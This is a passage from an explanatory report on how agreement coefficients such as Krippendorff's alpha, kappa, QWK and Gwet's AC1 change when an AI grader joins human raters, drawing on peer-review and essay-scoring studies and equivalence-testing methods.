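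These values are approximate because the published rating distributions combine both conferences and all years, including NeurIPS 2025, where the scale ran only from 1 to 6. The values for ICLR alone could differ. If DeepSeek-V3 gave ICLR papers an 8 much more often than its overall figures suggest, leniency would explain more of the fall and weak correlation would explain less.

The study's use of ordinal alpha is a smaller problem. Ordinal alpha equals interval alpha calculated after replacing each score with its rank, meaning its average position among all the scores. Redoing the calculation on ranks changes the implied correlations by less than 0.05.

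Two features of the data may also have made the models look worse. OpenReview, the website that hosts the papers, may hold versions that the authors revised after review, so a model could have read a better paper than the one the reviewers scored. Reviewers may have changed their ratings after reading each other's comments, which would raise the human alpha without making a reader who hadn't seen those comments more likely to agree with them.

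### A change of prompt

Żurawicki and colleagues also ran every model with a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 10, and computed alpha to measure agreement between each model's two sets of ratings. For GPT-5, alpha was 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. For all the other models it was near zero or negative, and the researchers conclude that the prompt's wording affected those models' ratings more than the papers' content did.

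That conclusion goes too far for some models. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave 93 per cent of papers an 8, and Qwen gave 88 per cent an 8 or a 9. Ratings that vary so little can't produce a high alpha, even if the model's underlying assessment of each paper hardly changed. GPT-5's 0.47 on NeurIPS papers may be too low because, for the 2025 papers, the main prompt used the six-point scale and the shorter one used a ten-point scale, so identical judgements would have produced different numbers.

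OpenReviewer gave almost the same mix of ratings with both prompts, so an alpha near zero between the two sets means that it gave those ratings to different papers. Yet with the main prompt, it agreed with the human reviewers nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Ratings that reflect that much of the reviewers' shared opinion should agree at least a little with the same model's ratings under the other prompt, and the study doesn't explain why they didn't.

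The alphas for augmented panels all come from the main prompt. A conference that used the shorter prompt with DeepSeek-V3 would be adding something very close to the constant grader, and could expect an alpha below 0.1. Persona matters too, since AI reviewers in *ReviewerToo* (2025) that were told to be permissive or critical diverged strongly from those with other personas. The results in the table therefore apply to a model together with a prompt, and a conference would have to repeat the measurement with its own model and prompt.

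### AI-written reviews and memorised ones

Some of the "human" reviews in the earlier study may have come from language models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had classified 21 per cent of these reviews as AI-generated. AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. If reviewers in the earlier study also pasted in a model's opinion, some of the added model's agreement with the panel would be agreement with other models, and its effect on alpha would look better than it should.

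Adding GPT-5 raised alpha more for reviews written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than for later ones, although any help from AI-written reviews should have been greatest after the release. At ICLR, the average gain was 0.022 for 2021 to 2023, whose reviews came before ChatGPT, and 0.007 for 2024 and 2025. At NeurIPS, it was 0.057 in 2021 and 2022 and 0.001 from 2023 on. AI-written reviews may still have inflated the later figures, but they can't explain the earlier gains.

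A more plausible explanation is that GPT-5 may have memorized the older papers' ratings and decisions, which had been public for years when OpenAI trained it. Its advantage over an extra human reviewer is almost entirely confined to those papers. OpenReviewer shows a similar pattern. Its largest drop at both conferences came in 2025, the year its training data is least likely to cover. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only 100 papers per year and the scales changed. Żurawicki and colleagues used only the 2025 papers to compare the criticisms in the reviews, in order to limit leakage from training data, but their average alphas include all five years.

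Other evidence on whether AI reviewers rely on memory of past decisions is mixed. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66 per cent for the year after its model's knowledge cutoff, about the same as human reviewers. Its performance therefore didn't depend on having seen the outcomes.

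Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, directly tested whether models remembered papers by giving them only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them and was right all 27 times it named a first author, while two recent OpenAI models recognised none. Recognition can also affect ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting all 11 decided papers that it claimed in its reviews to recognise, whereas about five acceptances would have been normal for papers with those outcomes.

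### Newer models

All five models in the study by Żurawicki and colleagues are now out of date. Studies of their successors report correlations and score distributions rather than the panel's alpha with and without the model, but the formula can convert some of these results into an expected change in alpha.

Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, after the first human reviews had appeared but before any decisions, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. ICLR now uses a scale from 1 to 4, and agreement between its reviewers is poor. Across 36,464 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two, which implies only about 0.15 between any two reviewers. Reviewers gave these ratings before discussion, which may partly explain why they agree so much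 less than the ICLR ratings from 2021 to 2025.

Guo asked each model to rate each paper and estimate its percentile among all submissions. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two reviewers' ratings, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer's ratings. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the corresponding correlations were 0.31 and 0.14 on 119 papers. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent intervals for both differences just include zero.

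The twenty models gave a rating of 2 or 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, whereas the human reviewers of the same papers gave a 1 or a 4 about one time in six. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the first 24 papers and to 87 per cent of the 119. Two human reviewers' ratings of those 119 papers correlate at about 0.10. Adding a grader that gave every paper a 2 would lower the alpha of three reviewers from 0.10 to about 0.07, but adding GPT-6.1 Sol's percentiles, converted to the reviewers' scale, would raise it to about 0.17. The same model reading the same papers could therefore lower or raise agreement, depending on whether the conference asked it for ratings or percentiles.

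As in essay scoring, how severely a model grades can change from one version to the next. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62 per cent a rating of 3 or 4, the two ratings that favour acceptance. Opus 5.5 gave those ratings to only 10 per cent, and it rated no paper higher than Opus 4.6 had. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles on a separate set of 57 papers.

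Opus 4.6 was even more generous on the first set of papers, rating them about 0.9 human standard deviations higher than the reviewers did, while Opus 5.5 was about as severe as the reviewers. If each version's ratings correlated with each reviewer's at 0.2, adding Opus 4.6 to a panel of three ICLR 2027 reviewers would lower alpha from 0.15 to about 0.08, and adding Opus 5.5 would leave it at 0.15.

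Opus 4.6 is not always lenient. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had it review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on that year's scale from 0 to 10. Its ratings of rejected papers and of ordinary accepted papers didn't differ significantly from the human averages, and it rated the papers chosen for oral presentation lower than the humans did. GPT-5.4's ratings followed a similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient throughout, giving rejected papers a median rating of 6, compared with 4 from the humans.

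Guo's results partly reconcile the two studies. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82 per cent of the first set of ICLR 2027 papers but only 28 per cent of the ICLR 2026 papers it didn't claim to recognise. Both sets were deliberately balanced samples, so they aren't directly comparable, but a model's severity depends on the papers and the form as well as the model.

GPT-5 shows the same instability. Its average rating was within 0.1 points of the reviewers' average in the study by Żurawicki and colleagues. But *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the lowest average rating of three AI reviewers at Agents4Science, a conference for papers by AI authors, at 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 6. The organisers had repeatedly adjusted the instructions to improve the models' correlation with human scores, but improving correlation does not correct severity.

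A model can also compare favourably with a human reviewer because the measure doesn't correct for chance. On 504 ICLR 2026 papers, *Style over Substance?* (2026) left out one human reviewer and compared that reviewer's score and each model's score with the average of the remaining reviewers. On a measure that equals 1 when the two scores match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the human reviewer 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. But a model can do well on this measure by staying near the middle of the scale, because the average of several reviewers is usually there too. Sonnet 4.6 had some ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but its 0.882 doesn't show whether adding it to the panel would raise or lower alpha.

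## Why coefficients and scales can disagree about the same grader

An added grader can lower agreement on one coefficient but not on another. For example, one grader from the earlier calculations ranks better than any human but is too lenient. It correlates at 0.70 with each of three humans, who correlate at 0.50 with one another, and its average score is one standard deviation above theirs.

| Coefficient | Three humans | With the AI grader |
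|---|---|---|
| ICC, consistency | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, average over pairs | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The grader would appear to have made the panel more reliable in a paper that reported only the consistency ICC, but less reliable in one that reported only alpha.

### Rankings and pass marks

The two ICCs differ only in whether they include the raters' differences in severity. In the augmented panel, the variance between items is 0.60, the variance between raters' averages is 0.25, and the residual variance is 0.40. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.60/1.25 = 0.48. Leaving out the 0.25 gives the consistency ICC, 0.60/1.00 = 0.60. Alpha is lower than either because it treats the severity difference as ordinary disagreement, which increases the denominator and reduces the numerator.

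Consistency is enough for a school that only ranks essays, but not for one with a fixed pass mark. Suppose the pass mark equals the human graders' average score and scores follow a normal distribution. Half the essays pass when only the humans' scores count, but about 62 per cent pass when the lenient grader's scores are included in the average. If the school raised the pass mark by a quarter of a standard deviation, consistency would be enough again.

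Severity does affect rankings if the AI grader scores only some of the essays. Those essays gain a quarter of a standard deviation over the rest, and the consistency ICC, which is computed on the essays that all four raters scored, does not reflect this gain.

### A grader that passes everything

Pass–fail marks produce a sharper conflict. Two humans mark 100 chatbot answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on 10, with each human passing five of those. The new AI grader passes all 100.

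| Measure | Two humans | With the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, average over pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (kappa) | 82% | 88% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The AI grader matches each human on 90 answers, as often as the humans match each other, so raw agreement stays the same. But the share of passes among all marks rises from 90 to 93 per cent, which raises the agreement expected from chance and so lowers kappa. Adding any constant grader halves the alpha of two humans, which explains most of the drop, and the grader's slight leniency explains the rest. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same statistic here. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that for two categories they differ only by (1 − kappa) divided by the number of marks.

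Statisticians have argued since at least 1990 about whether kappa should behave like this. That year, Feinstein and Cicchetti described the "kappa paradox", in which raters who agree on nearly everything get a low kappa because most items belong in one category. Quarfoot and Levine, in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, treat the same behaviour as a limitation of Fleiss' kappa, Conger's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Critics object that a coefficient meant to describe the raters changes with the mix of items. Someone who sees 90 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.44 may also reject usable marks because the kappa is low.

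Defenders reply that 90 per cent agreement can be no better than chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each put 95 per cent of items under the same label. They would agree on 90.5 per cent of items by chance, so 90 per cent agreement is worse than chance. If humans fail 90 per cent of answers, a grader that fails every answer has an accuracy of 90 per cent but a kappa of zero.

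Gwet's AC1 is the usual alternative to kappa. Both are calculated as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), but they estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and treats lopsided marks as a sign that few items were hard. With two categories and a pass rate p, chance agreement in AC1 is 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, this is 18 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in kappa. As p approaches 1, chance agreement approaches zero in AC1 and 100 per cent in kappa. This is why AC1 rises slightly when the AI grader joins, even though the grader's marks contain no information about the answers.

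*Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance* (Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues, 2026) shows with real marks how much the choice of coefficient matters. Two instructors and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, watched six recorded training scenarios and marked 84 checklist items as performed or omitted. The instructors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and the model agreed with them at 0.53 and 0.59, so adding it would lower the average pairwise kappa to about 0.63. Against the instructors' consensus, the model had a kappa of 0.62 and an AC1 of 0.77. A grader that marked every item as performed would have scored an AC1 of 0.58.

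When Dion and colleagues left out the two scenarios that contained no omissions, AC1 fell from 0.77 to 0.60, while kappa fell only from 0.62 to 0.56. These results don't support AC1's reputation for being less affected by how common each category is. The model credited 98 per cent of the actions that the team leader performed and caught 58 per cent of the omissions. The next table keeps those two rates fixed and varies only the share of actions performed. A grader that marks every action as performed has a kappa of zero in every row.

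| Share of actions performed | Kappa, AI model | AC1, AI model | AC1, always-performed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 69% (actual) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

As omissions become rarer, AC1 rises steadily, while kappa hardly changes until they are very rare. When 99 per cent of items are performed, AC1 is higher for the grader that always answers "performed" than for the AI model. Kappa and alpha are therefore better for deciding whether an added grader contributes anything, and a high AC1 means little unless the paper also reports a constant grader's AC1.

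The critics still have a point that kappa can be imprecise when few answers fail. In the pass–fail example, it depends mostly on the 15 answers that at least one human failed. If the humans had agreed to fail two of the ten answers they split on, raw agreement would have risen only from 90 to 92 per cent, but kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59. Adding more failing answers to the sample improves precision more than switching coefficients does.

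### Near misses and weighted kappa

On scales with more than two levels, coefficients also differ in how they count near misses. Unweighted kappa treats all mismatches alike, whereas quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts one three-point miss as much as nine one-point misses. Linear weighted kappa, which falls between the two, weights a mismatch by its size in points (*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, 2026). The invented AI grader that gave five essays exactly one point more than the teachers' median has an unweighted kappa of −0.19 with the median, because it never matches. Its linear weighted kappa is 0.36, its QWK 0.73, and its correlation 1.00.

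QWK is the standard measure in essay scoring, and leniency lowers it less than it lowers alpha. QWK computes chance disagreement from each rater's own distribution of scores, so a gap between two raters' averages raises chance disagreement along with observed disagreement. Alpha pools the scores first, so the same gap raises chance disagreement by only half as much. If a human and the grader correlate at r = 0.70 and the grader is lenient by one standard deviation, QWK is 0.47 and alpha is 0.36.

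Essay-scoring researchers have repeatedly criticised QWK. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, object to its use as the only measure. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that it depends on the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale, and that its squared penalty need not match how serious an error is under the rubric. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that its values can be unstable or misleading, depending on the dataset's size, the balance of scores and the range of the scale. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, the weighted counterpart of AC1. But AC2 treats chance agreement the same way as AC1, so it can also be too high for a grader that gives nearly everything the same score.

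Another common remedy is to add adjacent agreement, the share of items on which two scores differ by at most one point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) does this because both human and model scores clustered around their averages, which can distort QWK. But clustering distorts adjacent agreement even more. In the sample of American school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, 85 per cent of the human scores were 2, 3 or 4. A program that gave every essay a 3 would have an adjacent agreement of 85 per cent and a QWK of zero.

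### Severity and compression in simulation

Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, used a simulation to test how the coefficients react to known faults. The simulation gave each student a true ability, derived one human and one AI score from it on a scale from 0 to 4, and then distorted the AI scores with a severity difference, extra random error, range compression and other faults. It covered 216 combinations, each repeated 5,000 times.

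The three main coefficients, the absolute-agreement ICC, QWK and ordinal alpha, changed by almost the same amounts. In the runs with 1,000 students and little random error, a severity difference of half a standard deviation of ability lowered the ICC and QWK by 0.09 and ordinal alpha by about 0.10. With no severity difference, raising the AI grader's random error from low to high lowered all three by about 0.20. When range compression shrank the AI scores by 40 per cent, the odds of reaching the acceptable level fell by about 62 per cent for both the ICC and QWK.

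Yandi nevertheless concludes that the coefficients behave differently, with alpha by far the strictest, but this difference comes from the thresholds used. With 1,000 students and low random error, the ICC and QWK reached their thresholds in every run and alpha in only 3 per cent. When the threshold was 0.70 for all three, the ICC reached it in 21.1 per cent of all runs, alpha in 20.9 and QWK in 20.3. (The paper gives alpha's threshold as 0.67, but its results fit a threshold near 0.80 far better.) The results also don't support the paper's advice that QWK reveals compression more readily than the others.

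For one human and one AI grader with moderate faults, the choice among coefficients of absolute agreement makes little difference. The large disagreements arise when one coefficient is affected by severity and another isn't, or when nearly all the scores fall in one category.

### Merging score levels

The same marks can also give opposite results on a fine and a coarse scale. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, edited a language model's internal state to remove a falsehood and had two annotators label 25 of the resulting answers on five levels, including corrected, partial, unchanged and degraded. In the first round, one annotator was a language model. When a human replaced it, kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.54 on the five levels but fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on two levels, corrected or not.

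One sentence in the paper gives 0.45 for the two humans on five levels, which is almost certainly a slip for 0.54, the value reported everywhere else in the paper. The two humans chose the same label for 68 per cent of the answers, and the final mix of labels implies chance agreement of about 31 per cent, which gives (0.68 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.54.

Davide and Collovà suggest that the model agreed with the human about where a correction begins but missed the finer distinctions. It used only three of the five labels in 50 judgements and never chose "degraded", while the humans used four and five. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With about half the answers corrected, a kappa of 0.76 means agreement on 22 of the 25 and a kappa of 0.68 means agreement on 21, so the reversal on two levels depends on a single answer. The researchers also renamed one of the five labels between rounds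 because annotators had misread it, which may have helped the second pair agree.

Merging levels removes disagreements within a merged group and keeps those across the boundary, so a grader's effect depends on where the boundary lies. The table, which assumes normally distributed scores, shows this for a grader with good correlation (r = 0.6) and half the humans' spread, added to three humans whose scores correlate at 0.50.

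| Scale | Humans only | With the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale (alpha) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Pass mark at the humans' average (kappa) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Pass mark one standard deviation higher (kappa) | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Compression does no harm when the pass mark is at the average, because scores that move towards the average stay on the same side of it. At the higher pass mark, the humans pass 16 per cent of the items and the AI grader only 2 per cent, while AC1 rises from 0.74 to 0.78 in that row. Merging alone also lowers the humans' own coefficient from 0.50 to 0.33 or 0.28, so a coefficient for pass–fail marks isn't comparable with one for the full scale.

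Changing the scale before anyone scores, unlike merging levels afterwards, can change the judgements themselves. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in fineness. Absolute agreement between the humans' average and the models' average was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, although both groups were highly consistent internally on all three. The order was not the same for every kind of item. On open-ended tasks, such as rating summaries and chatbot conversations, the models' scores on one scale didn't agree well with their own scores on another, even after rescaling. An AI grader that raises alpha on one form may therefore lower it on another.

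If graders have a third option such as "cannot assess", a researcher can drop the items marked that way, count them as fails or keep them as a separate category. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the coefficient measures something different in each case. Dropping the items restricts the coefficient to those the grader judged, so the humans-only coefficient should cover the same items.

Rubrics with several criteria raise a similar problem. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a grader has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that 80 per cent of items meet and 0.2 on a hard one that 5 per cent meet. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, but averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

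### What to report together

A coefficient is most useful when reported with the mean difference, the spread of each rater's scores and the agreement between each pair of raters. Adding any one of the three graders in the next table to a panel of three humans lowers alpha from 0.50 to 0.45. The last column gives alpha after the school adjusts the grader's scores to have the same average and spread as the humans' scores.

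| AI grader | Mean difference | Spread | Correlation with each human | Alpha | Alpha after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Compressed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Weakly correlated | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The school should correct the first two and look for a replacement for the third, which it could not tell from alpha alone.

Essay-scoring researchers already report part of this. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses QWK, exact agreement and the standardised mean difference, whose sign shows whether a model is lenient or harsh. Yandi recommends a Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the mean difference between two raters and a range that should contain about 95 per cent of the individual differences. For the lenient grader in the table, that range runs from 0.5 standard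 deviations below a human's score to 2.5 above it. For two humans, it runs from 2.0 below to 2.0 above. The grader's differences from a human therefore vary less than the differences between two humans, but they average 1.0 standard deviation instead of zero.

The sign of a grader's errors matters because it shows whether the grader is lenient or harsh. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models scored 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B's scores differed from the average of nine humans' scores by a mean of 27.7 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 18.6. The mean signed errors were +23.0 and +9.5, so scores above the humans' average made up 92 per cent of LLaMA's total error and 76 per cent of Qwen's. But correcting for leniency wouldn't make either model a good grader, because their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

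For pass–fail marks, a two-by-two table of counts for each pair of raters serves the same purpose. It shows both raters' pass rates, which help explain why they agree. Raters can agree because they apply similar standards, but *Agreement and Alignment in Binary Rating Tasks* (Gianeselli, 2026) notes that they can also agree because of favourable base rates. The table also distinguishes a grader that passes bad answers from one that fails good ones. Kappa can't distinguish them, because swapping the counts of the two errors leaves it unchanged.

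A report should show the agreement between each pair of graders in a matrix rather than as an average. A grader that correlates at 0.9 with one human and at 0.3 with the other two leaves alpha at 0.50, just as another human would. This pattern could arise if a developer had tuned the grader on that one person's marks, and it would be visible only in the matrix.

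## Testing whether a change in agreement is real and acceptable

Suppose a school adds an AI grader to a panel of three teachers, and alpha on 100 essays falls from 0.50 to 0.47. The fall may be due to chance in the choice of essays, and alpha might have risen on another 100. Even if the fall is real, the school may accept a small loss of agreement in exchange for a grader that costs almost nothing. To decide whether to keep the grader, the school therefore has to estimate how uncertain the change is and set in advance the largest loss it would tolerate.

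### Resampling the essays

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is a paired bootstrap. The school draws 100 essays at random from its 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some essays appear several times and others not at all. It computes alpha on this resample for the teachers alone and for the teachers plus the AI grader, then records the difference. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in agreement.

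The five invented essays show how much the change can vary. On the original five, adding the grader lowers alpha by 0.12. In a resample that contains essay 3 twice and leaves out essay 2, adding the grader lowers alpha from 0.83 to 0.65, a drop of 0.18. In one that contains essays 2 and 5 twice and leaves out essays 3 and 4, alpha falls only from 0.83 to 0.76.

Both alphas must be computed from the same resample of essays, because a draw that lowers one tends to lower the other. Suppose each alpha has a standard error of 0.05 and the two correlate at 0.9 across resamples. The standard error of their difference is 0.022, and a fall from 0.50 to 0.44 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to −0.02. Someone who treated the two alphas as independent would get an interval from −0.20 to 0.08 and conclude that agreement had not changed. Checking whether the alphas' separate confidence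 intervals overlap leads to the same mistake.

The bootstrap works the same way whether the AI grader joins the panel or replaces a teacher. Only the marks used to calculate the second alpha differ. In both cases the interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which essays the school happened to use. It doesn't cover the possibility that three other teachers would have marked differently, or that the model would give the same essay a different mark tomorrow.

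### Difference, equivalence and non-inferiority

A researcher can use this interval for three tests. A test of difference checks whether the change could be zero. An equivalence test checks whether the change, whether up or down, is smaller than a chosen margin. A non-inferiority test checks only that agreement hasn't fallen by more than the margin. The table shows all three tests on invented results, with a margin of 0.04.

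| Change in alpha | 90% interval | Test of difference | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 | Significant fall | Pass | Pass |
| −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | No significant change | Fail | Fail |
| +0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Significant rise | Pass | Fail |

(The intervals are 90 per cent ones because each limit gets its own one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.)

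Researchers most often misread the second row. A result of "no significant change" can mean that the change is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) had a model score half of one rater's items on a task that involved judging similarity in summaries of computer code. They chose the items on which the model was most confident, and agreement didn't change significantly. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that agreement stayed the same. Replacing only half of a rater's scores also roughly halves any change, which makes it harder to detect.

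*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing a band of ±0.10 and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. Two people and a group of four language models scored 200 speeches from the British House of Commons on three qualities. For how well speakers justified their positions, agreement measured with Gwet's AC1 was 0.78 between the two people and 0.74 between the models and one of those people. The corresponding figures were 0.94 and 0.89 for respect towards social groups, and 0.48 and 0.48 for engagement with counterarguments. All three intervals lay inside the band.

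A fixed band allows very different relative increases in disagreement across these three qualities, though. Where the humans agree at 0.94, a loss of 0.10 would more than double disagreement, from 0.06 to 0.16. The same loss would raise it by less than a fifth where they agree at 0.48. Much of the debate about testing AI graders is therefore about how to choose the margin.

### Swapping the model for each human in turn

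He and colleagues take the margin from the humans themselves. They call their procedure a statistical Turing test, because a model passes if it blends into a group of annotators. It has five steps:

1. Compute alpha for a group of humans.
2. Replace each human in turn with the model, leaving blank any item that person left blank, and compute alpha for each mixed panel.
3. Repeat both steps on a few hundred resamples of the items, and average the human alphas and the mixed alphas.
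4. Compute alpha for a second group of humans who labelled the same items. The margin is the gap between the two human groups, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5.
5. Run two one-sided tests, one for a fall larger than the margin and one for a rise larger than the margin. The model passes only if it passes both.

He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, now an old model, on 100 items from each of two datasets. One contains film ratings from 1 to 5, and the other contains judgements of whether politicians' statements about COVID-19 were true.

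| | Film ratings | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in each human group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one seat | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one seat | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model, lower limit | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| p-value for the model, upper limit | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed on film ratings and failed on truthfulness. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fact-checking and write that the model made the truthfulness ratings less reliable. Their own averages don't support that, since alpha rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.100. The model failed at the upper limit, which means that the test couldn't rule out a rise larger than the margin. With the lower limit alone it would have narrowly passed. (One can tell which p-value belongs to which limit from the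 random labels, which lowered agreement and had trouble only at the lower one.)

The margin probably caused the failure. Over ten runs, the margin for truthfulness averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it must have been close to zero in some runs. The margin is small whenever the two human groups have similar levels of internal agreement, which isn't a good reason to hold the model to a stricter standard. If the gap between the groups is exactly zero, even another human couldn't pass the test.

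On average, however, the margin for truthfulness was too wide to separate useful graders from useless ones. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, because one annotator among 43 has little influence. The average margin was four times as large, so a grader that labeled at random could pass.

Another problem is that the t-tests count each resample as an observation, so running more resamples makes the p-values smaller without adding data. He and colleagues saw the p-values for film ratings fall as they increased the number of resamples from 50 to 500, and took this as a sign of stability. A confidence interval taken directly from the resampled differences avoids this problem, since more resamples only make its endpoints more precise.

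### Leaving out each human in turn

The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, doesn't use an agreement coefficient at all. It compares the model with one human at a time:

1. Leave out one human.
2. For each item, measure how closely that human's score matches the scores of the remaining humans, and how closely the model's score matches them.
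3. Compute the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the human, and the share on which the human matches at least as well as the model. Ties count in both shares.
4. Test whether the model's share is larger than the human's share minus a margin, ε. If so, the model wins against this human.
5. Repeat for every human, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Compute the winning rate, the proportion of humans against whom the model wins. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

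The margin, ε, represents the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues recommend setting it at 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 when they are trained but not expert, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With experts, a model could win if it did at least as well as the human on 75 per cent of items, even if the human did at least as well as the model on 90 per cent. The researchers also recommend using at least three humans and 50 to 100 items.

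The AI grader that is one point too generous does badly in this comparison on the five invented essays. Whichever teacher is absent, the grader matches the other two at least as well as that teacher on only two essays, while the teacher does at least as well as the grader on all five. The gap between these proportions is 0.6, three times the largest recommended margin. Subtracting one point from each of the grader's marks reverses the result. The grader then does at least as well as the absent teacher on all five essays, while teachers A, B and C do at least as well as the grader on four, three and four essays respectively.

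The test compares the model with people rather than one panel with another, so a school can use it whether it wants to add a grader or replace a teacher. But passing the test doesn't show what will happen to alpha.

Counting ties in both shares also makes the test easy to pass when nearly all scores are the same. In SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, experts gave 89 per cent of the scores for factual consistency as 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass. Something similar happened with Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, which was the only one that gave 5s about as often as the experts. It matched the other experts at least as well as the absent expert did on 87 per cent of items, compared with about 45 per cent for other models. But across all four qualities of the summaries, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12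 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores.

### Replacing one score per item

Both of these tests need the same people to score many of the same items. Large annotation projects often don't work like that, and 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected don't meet this requirement. Their own procedure, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human scores per item but doesn't need to know who gave them:

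1. Draw a resample of the items, as in the ordinary bootstrap.
2. For each item in it, draw k of the human scores at random, usually three.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one randomly chosen score in it with the model's.
4. Compute alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed one.
5. Add the margin to this difference.
6. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

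The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, k is the number of scores in the panel, and k_c is the panel size for which the researcher chose c. By default, c is 0.1 and k_c is 3. If three humans have an alpha of 0.50, their disagreement is 0.50, and the margin is 0.1 × 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.05. The researcher needs good evidence that the mixed panel's alpha is above 0.45. With five humans and the same alpha, the margin shrinks to 0.1 × 3/5 × 0.50 = 0.03.

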